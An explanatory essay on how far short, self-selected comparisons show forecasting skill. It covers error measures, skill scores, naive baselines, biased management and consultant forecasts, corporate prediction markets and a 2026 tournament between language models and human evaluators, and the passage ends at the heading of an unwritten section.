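# How much a short, self-selected comparison shows about forecasting skill

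## What is being claimed when a method "beats" management or consultants?

Companies forecast their own sales, revenue and costs, and use the forecasts to plan hiring, stock and spending. Managers usually make these forecasts, sometimes with consultants' help. Statistical methods and, more recently, AI systems can make them too. People who sell or champion such a method often publish a comparison reporting that, over some period, its forecasts were closer to the actual results than the managers' or consultants' were. This is a head-to-head comparison, in which someone scores two forecasters on the same quantities and reports only the difference between their scores.

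Most comparisons of this kind are self-selected. The party that publishes one gains from a favourable result and could have chosen a different period or published nothing. The result may still be true, but it differs from one in an open tournament, such as those on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where the organisers choose the questions and publish the scores of both winners and losers.

In an invented example, a vendor sells an AI system that forecasts a company's quarterly revenue. The vendor reports that the system's forecasts were closer to actual revenue than management's in 6 of 8 quarters, and gives no further detail. Claims of this form are common.

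### The choices behind "6 of 8"

To arrive at the count of six, someone first had to choose what to forecast, how far ahead to forecast it, which quarters to include, how to measure error and whom to compare the method with.

A company can forecast revenue as one total or customer by customer, and the choice can decide which method wins. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, tested this at Field Nation, an American marketplace for on-site technicians. The firm's working forecast takes the same month of last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. On the market total it came second of 19 methods, and no rival was significantly better. On individual customers it came 23rd of 25, and 19 rivals were significantly better. The two rankings also covered different methods and starting dates, so the researchers reran both with the same 19 methods and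 the same dates. The firm's forecast came second on the total and 17th on the customers, and a vendor could truthfully publish either ranking. Almost any method can follow the total because the separate rises and falls of thousands of customers largely cancel out. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer in the test moves by 32%.

Lead time is easier to overlook. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last data point a forecaster has seen, and the horizon as the distance from there into the future. Suppose management commits to a number before the quarter begins and the vendor's system runs in week ten. The system has seen most of the quarter's sales, so we should expect it to win. The paper also describes a model that supposedly forecasts one day ahead but needs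 statistics on the whole of the current day. It can't be run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast on the day it is meant to predict.

The eight quarters are the window, the period the comparison covers. Errors from one window may reflect patterns peculiar to it, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that such results may not carry over to other phases of business, such as the Christmas season. A vendor who can choose the first and last quarters also has many windows to pick from.

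The choice of forecaster to compare against also matters. Management is a natural choice, since the company would otherwise use its forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, agrees that the current method is usually a reasonable alternative, but he also describes an unfair comparison. The developers of one model let it learn from 28 past observations and gave the rival model two. They also fitted their own model to recent data and the rival to older data. The vendor's report doesn't include a naive forecast, one that needs no insight, such as "same as last year".

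Who made these choices, and when, matters as much as what they were. Petropoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, a survey of the field, warn that developers of a new method may pick accuracy measures, competitors or test data that exaggerate its benefits. Armstrong recommends fixing the criteria before making the forecasts and disclosing any proprietary interest in a method. In the invented case, the vendor made every choice, and a reader can't tell whether it did so before seeing the results.

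### Measuring the miss

A point forecast is a single number: revenue will be $104 million. The usual way to score one in business is the absolute percentage error, which is the size of the miss, ignoring its direction, divided by the actual value. If the system forecast $104 million, management forecast $93 million and revenue came in at $100 million, the errors are:

> System: |104 − 100| / 100 = 4%  
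> Management: |93 − 100| / 100 = 7%

Averaging these over all the quarters gives the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. A forecast of 50 when the actual value is 100 has an error of 50%, while a forecast of 100 when the actual value is 50 has an error of 100%, although both miss by the same amount. Armstrong notes that MAPE therefore favours low forecasts for quantities that cannot fall below zero. The formula also divides by zero when the actual value is zero, and gives enormous errors when it is near zero. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) shows how readily this happens with ordinary data, such as monthly sales of a lubricant that are zero in some months.

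These details can change who wins. Armstrong reports a test in which he and Fred Collopy ranked 11 methods on 18 yearly series from a well-known forecasting competition, using each of six error measures. The median correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.40, where 1 would mean the measures agreed perfectly.

The vendor counted wins instead of using any of these measures. Armstrong discusses a similar measure called Percent Better, the share of cases in which a method has a smaller error than a forecast that repeats the last known value. He rates its reliability as good, because an extreme error counts as only one lost case. Hyndman and Koehler leave such counts out of their comparison, because "they do not indicate the size of the errors". Both judgements are sound. Someone ranking methods over hundreds of series wants a measure that a few extreme values cannot distort, but someone setting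 one company's budget may care more about one extreme quarter than about all the rest.

A system can easily beat management in most quarters and still have a larger average error. Suppose that in the six quarters it won, the system missed by 3% and management by 4%, and that in the two it lost, the system missed by 12% and management by 2%. The system's average error would be 5.25%, compared with 3.5% for management.

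> System: (6 × 3% + 2 × 12%) / 8 = 5.25%  
> Management: (6 × 4% + 2 × 2%) / 8 = 3.5%

The vendor can still report 6 of 8, and management's forecasts were still the more accurate on average.

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event: there is a 70% chance that revenue will exceed $100 million. No single outcome can show that 70% was right or wrong, so it needs a different kind of score. The standard one is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For each forecast, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. For the 70% forecast this gives:

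> Revenue exceeds $100 million: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09  
> Revenue does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones for yes-or-no events.

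Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who states only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His score achieves this aim. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term does not depend on *q*, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerated confidence and excessive caution therefore both worsen the score on average.

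### Three statements in one result

If the vendor's count is correct and management had the same information at the same time, the system's forecasts were closer than management's in 6 of these 8 quarters. This is a claim about the past that anyone with both sets of forecasts and the company's accounts can check.

Few people would buy a forecasting system on that alone. Buyers take the result to mean that if the same managers kept forecasting beside the system, it would usually be closer than they are in quarters nobody has scored yet. That is a claim about a tendency, and eight quarters are only a sample of it. The tendency may also change. Granziera and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Predicting Relative Forecasting Performance*, a study of forecasts of American inflation and industrial production, start from the observation that the relative performance of forecasting models changes over time.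 Managers may also improve once they know that someone is scoring them, or start to copy the system's number.

The most ambitious reading is that the system has lasting skill. Skill here is a technical term from meteorology. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines accuracy as the level of agreement between forecast and truth, and skill as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast, such as "no change" or the long-run average. The distinction exists because some weather is easy to forecast. In a small example in Brier's paper, ten real forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions, and forecasting "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had improved on the bare frequency of rain. A buyer also needs a reason to expect the advantage to continue on new cases, which this definition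 doesn't supply.

A method can beat its opponent and still have no skill. Suppose management's forecasts miss by 9% on average, the system's by 7%, and those of a clerk who copies last year's figure by 5%. The system is better than this management, but the company should use the clerk's forecasts. A system with real skill might also lose to an exceptionally good finance team, coming closer in only 2 quarters of 8, and a vendor would be unlikely to publish that result.

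### Two published claims

Real claims look much like the invented one. C3 AI, which sells AI software to large firms, published *Reducing a Global Professional Services Company's Sales Forecast Surprises Up to 9x* as a customer story, a form of advertising. *AI-Powered Forecasting*, by the finance practitioner Sakshi Jain (2026), describes running AI forecasts beside an unnamed company's own "for two consecutive quarters". Both are useful examples of the claim, but neither gives outsiders enough information to judge how accurate the forecasts were.

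| | C3 AI | Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Sales"; the system forecasts monthly bookings, among other things | Revenue, with remarks on separate business lines |
| Lead time | System: day 1 of each month. Customer: start of each "fiscal period", of unstated length | Not given |
| Window | Not given | Two quarters side by side; separately, 12 months of past data |
| Error measure | "93% accuracy" against "off by 60%", neither defined | Mean absolute error, in per cent |
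| Opponent | The customer's own forecast | The company's own forecast |
| Live or on past data | Not given | Both, but the error figures for total revenue come from past data |
| Naive forecast | None | None |

C3 AI reports that the customer's average forecast "was off by 60%" and that the new system reached 93% accuracy. If 93% accuracy means an average error of 7%, the improvement is 60 divided by 7, or about 8.6 times, which may be where the "9x" in the title comes from. C3 AI does not confirm this or state that the two figures cover the same months. The story mentions an influx of healthcare business during COVID. If the 60% dates from that period and the 93% from a calmer time after the software arrived, the two methods were not tested on the same task.

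The 60% figure is also odd because C3 AI describes the customer as a firm with annual revenue of over $20 billion and steady yearly growth. Forecasts of such a firm's total revenue are unlikely to be off by 60% on average, so the figure probably refers to something narrower and more erratic, perhaps one division's monthly bookings. A further claim is that the system predicts which deals the customer will win with about 80% accuracy. Whether that shows skill depends on how many deals the customer usually wins. If it loses four in five, predicting a loss every time would be just as accurate.

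C3 AI also advertises potential extra revenue of about $30 million in healthcare and $270 million in US consulting. These claims are about what the working group on verification calls value, meaning how much a forecast helps with decisions. A buyer can't tell from them how close the forecasts came to the actual results.

Jain gives far more detail. The company's staff built its "driver-based" forecast from business assumptions, such as the share of prospective deals that would close. The forecast for professional services was repeatedly 8 to 12% too high because a vice-president supplied optimistic assumptions. Jain and the company's analysts fitted statistical and machine-learning models to 24 months of records and tested them on the next 12. A combination of models had a mean absolute error of 4.1% on revenue, compared with 8.7% for the driver-based forecast.

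Those figures come from the 12-month backtest, a test on events whose outcomes were already known. Jain gives no separate error for total revenue for the two quarters of side-by-side forecasting. The team tried several approaches, and the 4.1% is the result for the combination. Almost all the improvement came from two revenue lines, professional services and expansion (extra sales to existing customers), where human bias had been worst. Cutting the vice-president's forecast by a tenth might have achieved much of the gain in professional services, but Jain does not report trying it.

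Jain reports where people forecast better than the statistical model, which vendors seldom do. When the company launched a new product tier in month 7 of the test, the model forecast zero revenue from it because it had no history to learn from. After a mid-year price rise, the model needed three months of new data to adjust. When the market shrank in month 10, the driver-based forecast caught the slowdown two months earlier than the model because a sales leader could see deals slipping. These events all fell in or near the second half of the 12-month test. A comparison of only those months might have favoured the managers, but Jain doesn't publish the month-by-month errors needed to check.

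## How accurate are the forecasts of managers and consultants?

Beating management in 6 of 8 quarters is much less impressive if management forecasts badly or wasn't trying to forecast at all. A company produces many numbers about its own future, including guidance for investors, budgets, sales quotas and production plans, and a vendor can call any of them "management's forecast".

### Numbers that are not best guesses

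Companies listed on a stock exchange often publish guidance, a statement of the earnings or revenue they expect. Besides being accurate, managers want to shift investors' expectations, avoid lawsuits and appear transparent, according to a Hong Kong University of Science and Technology article on research by Gilles Hilary, Charles Hsu and Rencheng Wang (HKUST, 2016). A manager who would like to announce good news later can set guidance a little low. Stock analysts, who publish their own estimates of company earnings, may also have a reason to set them low. *Do Analysts Sacrifice Forecast Accuracy for Informativeness?* mentions earlier studies of analysts' incentives to publish estimates that managers can beat.

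Low guidance alone could produce the vendor's result. Suppose management privately expects revenue of $100 million every quarter but publishes guidance of $95 million so that it can beat it. Over eight quarters, revenue comes in at $96, $97, $98, $99, $100, $101, $102 and $103 million, above the guidance every time. A system that forecasts $100 million every quarter is closer than the guidance in the six strongest of the eight quarters, even though its forecast only matches what management already believed.

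Investors who know that a manager's forecasts are always $5 million too low can add the $5 million back. Hilary, Hsu and Wang argue that consistency makes managers' forecasts more useful than accuracy does. A head-to-head comparison of raw errors doesn't measure that consistency.

Budgets and goals raise a similar problem, because companies use them to motivate people. Google set quarterly goals for measures such as user numbers and launch dates, and officially advised choosing goals that staff would meet 65% of the time. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, describe one goal, hiring a senior executive for a new project, that Google missed six quarters in a row. Employees could bet on the company's goals in an internal market, and they had bet heavily that Google would miss this one. An outsider who treated the goal as management's forecast and predicted failure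 each quarter would have beaten management all six times.

A salesperson whose quota depends on a sales estimate has a reason to keep it low, while a product manager who wants a bigger marketing budget has a reason to raise it. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) cites a study of product managers at one multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought office politics influenced their forecasts. It also cites an American survey in which about 70% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British survey that found no tendency either way. So a reader can't assume that a particular company's estimate is too low or too high.

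People sometimes make forecasts without having decided what the number means. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, describe a British retailer whose staff adjusted their software's sales forecasts. The staff were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shops would rarely run out. When scored as sales forecasts, the numbers they had raised had an average error of 65%, up from 32% before the change. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, for example, they might enter 550, which may be a sensible amount to stock even though it is a poor forecast of sales.

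### What managers know that outsiders don't

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share with those of analysts, who follow the same listed companies from outside. Analysts were more accurate when a firm's fortunes moved with the wider economy, for example with gross domestic product or energy costs. Managers were more accurate when the firm had unusually high inventories or spare capacity, or was making a loss. In those cases, earnings depend on decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, such as whether to cut prices to clear excess stock.

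Analysts often specialise in one industry, but Hutton and colleagues found no evidence that this gave them an advantage over managers in forecasting firms whose results move with the rest of their industry.

*Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (2021), an article on Columbia Law School's corporate-law blog, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports research in which managers' accuracy relative to analysts improved in downturns. The article's explanation is that managers can better infer what a downturn will do to their own firm. This finding is compatible with that of Hutton and colleagues, who sorted firms by how closely they track the economy rather than comparing good times with bad. Managers can improve relative to analysts in a recession and still be less accurate than them at some firms.

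Managers have another advantage, unrelated to foresight. Bradshaw et al. (2010) point out that managers can influence the earnings their company reports, because accounting rules leave them some discretion, and can influence analysts' forecasts through guidance. A manager who forecasts earnings of $2.00 a share and then reports $2.00 may have forecast well or chosen the accounting that produced the figure.

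This makes the vendor's eight quarters harder to interpret. If energy prices drove revenue in most of them, a system that follows energy prices could beat managers who would forecast much more accurately than it in a year of plant closures and price changes.

### When managers adjust the software's forecast

In many companies that make or sell goods, software produces a first forecast of demand for each product and staff then change it. The software usually extrapolates from past sales, so it can't take account of next month's promotion, but the staff can. Comparing both forecasts with actual sales shows how much the staff's judgement adds to accuracy.

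For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and the retailer that confused forecasts with stock levels. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time, and staff at the food company changed 91% of the forecasts their software produced.

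At the three manufacturers the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That modest gain is the net result of downward changes that helped a great deal and upward changes that, on average, did harm. The 2006 working paper gives the errors for the products that staff adjusted:

| Three manufacturers | Staff raised the forecast | Staff lowered the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts | 4,013 | 3,392 |
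| Mean error, software alone | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Mean error, after the change | 39.6% | 26.6% |
| Median error, software alone | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| Median error, after the change | 17.6% | 15.7% |

When staff raised a forecast, the median error fell, but the mean error rose by more than 10 points because some of the increases were far too large. Lowering a forecast reduced both the median and the mean error.

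Optimism is the most likely reason for the difference. Over a third of the upward changes at the manufacturers were in the wrong direction. For example, the software might predict 600 units, staff might raise this to 650, and the company might sell 580. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters pick up the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. They also suspected that staff might have predicted real increases too early, by expecting a promotion to work sooner than it did, but they found no evidence of this.

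Large changes were more often in the right direction than small ones. Among upward changes at the manufacturers, 74% of the larger half moved the forecast the right way, compared with 55% of the smaller half. Senior managers may later question a large change, so forecasters probably make one only when they have solid information, while many of the small changes look like tinkering.

These companies made their forecasts between 2003 and 2005, for single products one month or one week ahead, so the error rates are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast of total revenue would be today. The pattern is still relevant to judging a vendor's claim. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast, the companies' own software had a smaller mean error than the final, approved number. A vendor could therefore have beaten "management" on those products, by that measure, using the customer's own software.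 At the retailer, repeating last week's sales would have given a smaller average error than either the software or the staff.

### Employees' bets against the official forecast

Some companies set up internal prediction markets to test whether their employees together knew more than the official forecast contained. Employees trade contracts whose value depends on a future result, such as next week's sales. They buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, so the price serves as the group's forecast. This forecast is a useful comparison for an AI system because it shows how much a company could improve its forecasts without buying the system.

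Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, describe an early market at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard that forecast the company's sales better than its traditional methods did. Gillen, Plott and Shum tested a related method, modelled on racetrack betting, at the chip maker Intel. They report in *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* that the employees' forecast was more accurate than the official one 59% of the time. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, the Intel test covered 46 combinations of product and period. If the 59% refers to those, the employees won about 27 and lost 19, and 46 coin tosses would give at least 27 heads roughly one time in seven. In the abstract of the published version, *A Pari-Mutuel-Like Mechanism for Information Aggregation* (2017), Gillen, Plott and Shum replace the percentage with "often" and add that the forecasts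 were especially accurate over short horizons and for direct sales.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied much larger markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate that they do not name in the published version. They measured accuracy by the mean squared error, the average of the squared misses, which penalises large misses heavily.

| Firm | What the market forecast | Opponent | Observations | Market's squared error compared with the opponent's |
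|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six vehicle lines | Official expert forecast | 78 | 26% lower |
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges set by an expert | 257, on 52 questions | 27% lower |
| Third firm | Economic figures | Ranges set by an expert | 1,330, on 185 questions | 8% lower |
| Third firm | Economic figures | Over-or-under thresholds | 748, on 296 questions | 9% lower |

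Squaring the errors makes the gains look bigger than they are in units a manager would use. The square root of Ford's ratio of 0.742 is 0.86, so if the official forecast typically missed by 10,000 vehicles, the market would have missed by about 8,600, an improvement of 14%.

Only Ford had an official forecast to compare with the market's. At the other two firms, the expert forecast came from setting up the market. Someone like the product manager for Gmail divided the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz calculated a forecast from the boundaries. They acknowledge that these experts may have put in less effort than Ford's forecasters did. The markets also had a little more time, since the comparison used prices from the first 24 hours of trading.

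The Ford test was fairer. The company issued its official forecast 11 days before the week it covered, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared it with the market price from just before it was issued. Hardly any of the traders could see the official forecast. But the Ford evidence is also the weakest. If the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Even that figure assumes 78 independent forecasts, when they cover six vehicle lines over the same 13 weeks, and one bad week for the car market could make the forecasts for all six less accurate.

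Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the best combination of the two forecasts at Ford put a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the expert, so the expert had information that the market forecast lacked. A head-to-head comparison doesn't show this. The company might do best by averaging the two forecasts, even though one is more accurate.

These results may somewhat overstate how well the markets did. Cowgill had worked for Google and received research funding from it, and a firm whose market had failed would have had less reason to share its data. Still, at each of these companies, employees playing for small prizes (several $100 gift certificates at Ford) beat the official forecast, or at least an expert's quick estimate. If an AI vendor beats a company's official forecast by 10 or 15%, the company's own staff might have done as well.

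### Consultants and their clients

A consultant usually works for someone who hopes for a particular answer. Suppose a company wants to build a toll road and commissions a traffic forecast, which lenders and officials will use to decide whether to support the project. A low forecast could end the project and any further work for the consultant, while a high one can't be checked against actual traffic until the road opens years later.

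Fildes and Goodwin observe that most construction projects take longer and cost far more than forecast. They suggest that some forecasters deliberately misrepresent the figures to win contracts, citing work by Flyvbjerg and colleagues on demand forecasts for transport projects, but they think honest optimism also plays a significant part. Fildes and colleagues write that the costs of a new investment are usually forecast too low and its benefits too high, and that the British Treasury considered the problem common enough to issue guidelines on it.

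An outside observer can't tell whether an optimistic forecast was sincere. Either way, a rival can beat the consultant by lowering the traffic forecast and raising the cost estimate, without knowing anything about roads. So if an AI system beats commissioned forecasts, it may be because nobody was paying it to be optimistic. That would benefit the lender, but a lender could get much of the same benefit by applying a standard correction for optimism to every forecast a promoter submits.

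### The 2026 venture tournament

Researchers can remove most of the incentives that affect company forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same information and asking only for accuracy. *Human vs Large Language Models* (Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru, 2023), an early test of this kind, compared how well 123 people and five large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, forecast retail sales with and without promotions. The models had no consistent advantage. ChatGPT-4 and Bing did about as well as people, and the other three did worse.

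Later models have done much better. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked 19 of them to predict which projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that don't exist yet. The study used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, each with a goal of at least $10,000. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, two at a time, and predicted which project would raise more. It compared all 435 possible pairs in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the projects were ranked by how many comparisons they won.

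The human opponents were 346 managers and three investors. The managers were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading American business school who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital. They sorted all 30 summaries on paper, on camera and without any software.

The study's great strength is its timing, which makes it better protected against hindsight than most published claims about forecasting in business. All the evaluators made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive before they knew the results. The projects had launched after the models' training ended, so no model could have memorised how they turned out. Three of the campaigns were due to close on 1 or 2 November, but the summaries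 left out how much each project had raised so far, for people and models alike.

To score each ranking, Csaszar and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if the predicted and actual orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With no ties, the formula is:

> ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of projects and *d* is the gap between a project's predicted and actual places. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74. With 30 projects, this means its predictions were typically about 6 places off, compared with about 12 for a random ordering. OpenAI's GPT-5 and most of its variants scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best investor scored 0.45, the worst 0.04, and the managers' combined ranking 0.19.

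The study's abstract mentions 870 comparisons and 346 managers, but the evidence about accuracy comes from 30 outcomes. Each of the 435 pairs reuses the same 30 results. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval for the best model's correlation:

> ½ × ln(1.74 / 0.26) = 0.95  
> 0.95 ± 1.96 / √(30 − 3) = 0.57 to 1.33  
> Converted back to correlations: 0.52 to 0.87

Another 30 projects of the same kind could therefore have produced a merely decent score or a superb one. Csaszar and colleagues tested the gaps directly by repeatedly redrawing the 30 projects at random. The model's lead over the managers' ranking was very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor was less certain (p = 0.063) and misses the usual 5% threshold.

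That test also doesn't account for Gemini being singled out because it had the highest score of 19 models. Any score on 30 projects is part ability and part luck, and the highest of 19 probably includes more good luck than most. The researchers repeated the exercise with 26 new projects and no human opponents. Gemini scored about 0.63, while GPT-5-high, a version of GPT-5 set to reason at length, scored 0.69. Luck may explain only part of the drop in Gemini's score, because the second set was harder: many projects raised almost nothing and were difficult to rank. The best investor was also singled out for having the highest score, though of only three, so luck may have raised that score too. A comparison that doesn't single out top scorers still favours the AI systems. The 19 models averaged 0.51 on the first set, even with several small and outdated models included.

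The result is less clear-cut on other measures. According to the study's summary, the strongest human ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly, compared with 79% for Gemini. Smelser (2026) repeats this comparison in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, a University of Michigan press release. But in their detailed results, Csaszar and colleagues report 67% for the best investor, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better than 60% does.

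An investor cares more about finding the few big successes than about ranking the failures. A second measure therefore adds up the money raised by each evaluator's top five picks, as a share of what the true top five raised. Random picks would capture 19% on average. The investor with the highest correlation captured 50%, while the managers, who had done very badly on correlation, captured 85%. The only other evaluators above 83% were 11 AI models. This measure is also fragile, because two products, a finger-worn controller for computer users and a modular vacuum cleaner, account for 78% of the money raised by the top five. Any evaluator that picked both was bound to score well.

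These opponents may have been weaker than the best human forecasters. Each of the 346 managers compared only three pairs of projects, for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus, and the researchers pooled the answers into one ranking. The consent form described accuracy as agreement with "the collective wisdom of the crowd", which some participants may have taken to mean agreeing with one another. None of the managers was forecasting for their own company, so they lacked the inside knowledge that helped managers in the study by Hutton and colleagues. The investors had relevant experience, but nobody had selected them for a record of accurate forecasts. Csaszar makes a similar point in the press release, saying that strategic foresight has no recognised champion to beat, as chess had in Garry Kasparov.

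The tournament also covers only one website, one category of product and one kind of success, money raised in a few weeks. That depends on how a pitch appeals to the public, which a model trained on enormous amounts of public writing may be well placed to judge. The tournament doesn't test forecasts of whether the company then delivers the product and makes a profit. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge this, and don't claim that their result extends to business strategy in general.

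A more basic gap is that Csaszar and colleagues compared their evaluators with random ordering and with one another, but not with a simple rule that a person could apply in a minute. One such rule ranks every physical product above every app, website and piece of software, and treats the projects within each group as tied. On their published list of projects, this ranking has a correlation of 0.63 with the money raised.

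This rule was derived from the results, so it has the benefit of hindsight. On the second set of projects, the unchanged rule scores about 0.58, compared with 0.63 for Gemini and 0.69 for GPT-5-high. The best models beat the rule on both sets, but by much less than they beat the people. On the first set, the rule would have beaten all three investors and the managers' combined ranking.

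## Would a naive forecast have done as well?

A simple rule also beat the first serious attempt to forecast tornadoes in the United States. In the spring of 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the centre and east of the country, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, gives the combined results:

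| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%, and made 95 mistakes. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who answered "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, with 51 mistakes.

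Finley's forecasts still contained information. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his other forecasts. If he had stated those two figures as probabilities, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, a 14% improvement on the 0.0179 he would have scored by giving the overall tornado frequency of 1.8% every time. Both scores benefit from hindsight, because nobody knew these frequencies until the season was over. Counting correct answers penalised him for issuing warnings that would usually be false alarms, although a farmer would probably want to hear about a 28% chance of a tornado.

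### The skill score

A skill score compares a method's error with that of a reference forecast on the same cases:

> Skill score = 1 − (method's error / reference forecast's error)

A perfect method scores 1, and a method only as good as the reference scores 0. A negative score means the method's errors were larger than the reference's, and the score has no lower limit.

Whether Finley's forecasts look skillful depends on the reference they are compared with. If each wrong forecast counts as one error, he made 95 errors, while someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have made only 51. But someone who issued 100 warnings at random would have made about 147.4 errors on average.

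> Against always saying "no tornado": 1 − 95 / 51 = −0.86  
> Against random warnings: 1 − 95 / 147.4 = +0.36

Both figures are correct. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a web page from an Australian weather research centre, reports the second as a 36% improvement on random chance. According to Murphy, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle worked out the same score in 1888 but did not claim that it had any scientific value.

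The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research notes that random chance is seldom the best reference. Meteorologists more often use persistence, which repeats the latest value, or climatology, which gives the long-run average (or the long-run frequency, for a yes-or-no event). Businesses with busy and quiet seasons need seasonal persistence, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. If people are betting on an event, the market price can serve as the reference, and it is often much harder to beat.

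Suppose a toy shop took $60 million in each of the first three quarters of last year and $120 million in the last, which included Christmas. In the first quarter of this year it takes $63 million. Persistence would have forecast $120 million and missed by $57 million, while seasonal persistence would have forecast $60 million and missed by $3 million. If a vendor's system missed by $6 million, its skill score would be +0.89 against persistence and −1.00 against seasonal persistence. The vendor could truthfully publish the first score, but persistence is a poor baseline here because it ignores the drop in sales after Christmas.

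The period used to calculate a long-run average also matters. In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton objected that Gilbert's way of allowing for chance used the frequency of tornadoes during the test instead of in earlier years. Murphy agrees that this underestimates skill, because a forecaster gets no credit for recognising that a season will be unusually stormy. The fair reference for the vendor's eight quarters is an average that someone could have calculated before the first quarter began.

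### The vendor's eight quarters

Suppose a buyer obtains all the forecasts behind the vendor's "6 of 8" and finds that the system's average error is 4% and management's is 6%. The buyer then tries a rule that repeats last year's growth. If revenue in a given quarter rose 10% last year, from $90 million to $99 million, the rule adds another 10% and forecasts $108.9 million. The rule's average error over the eight quarters is 3%.

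> Against management: 1 − 4 / 6 = +0.33  
> Against "repeat last year's growth": 1 − 4 / 3 = −0.33

The vendor can truthfully advertise an error one-third smaller than management's. But the growth rule, which is free to use, has an error half the size of management's. Management may have a reason to forecast low, and that incentive doesn't affect a formula.

A buyer can often run this test without the vendor's help, because the growth rule uses only past revenue, which any listed company publishes. If the vendor has disclosed the system's average error for a named period, the buyer can calculate the growth rule's error for the same period and compare the two.

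The buyer should choose the rule before looking at how well it did, based on facts about the business, such as seasonal sales and steady growth. Someone who tries twenty rules on the same eight quarters may well find one that beats the system by luck. Judging the system against that rule would be as unfair to the vendor as a hand-picked period is to management.

The working group warns that skill scores can also be unstable in small samples. The growth rule's 3% average error could come from seven quarters with errors of 2% and one with an error of 10%. If the system missed by 4% every time, its skill score would be −0.33 with the bad quarter included and −1.00 without it. The system is less accurate than the rule in both cases, but the size of the gap depends heavily on a single quarter.

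### Errors measured in units of the naive forecast

Percentage errors are hard to compare across companies, because an error of 4% might be excellent for a start-up and poor for a water utility. Hyndman and Koehler proposed dividing by the naive forecast's error instead. Their measure is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

> MASE = average size of the method's misses / average change from one period to the next in the earlier data

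MASE divides the system's average error by the average error that persistence would have made on the data available before the test. If a company's revenue has typically changed by $10 million from one quarter to the next, and the system misses by $5 million on average, its MASE is 0.5. Unlike percentage errors, MASE can be calculated when some of the actual values are zero. It is undefined only if every earlier value was the same.

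A MASE below 1 doesn't prove that a method beat the naive forecast during the test, because the denominator is the naive forecast's average error in an earlier period. If the test quarters were unusually calm and revenue changed by only $3 million a quarter, the system would still have a MASE of 0.5, but the naive forecast would have scored 0.3. The denominator is also based on forecasts one period ahead, which are easier to make than forecasts a year ahead. To tell whether a method beat the naive forecast, a reader also needs the naive forecast's score on the same test.

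### The M competitions

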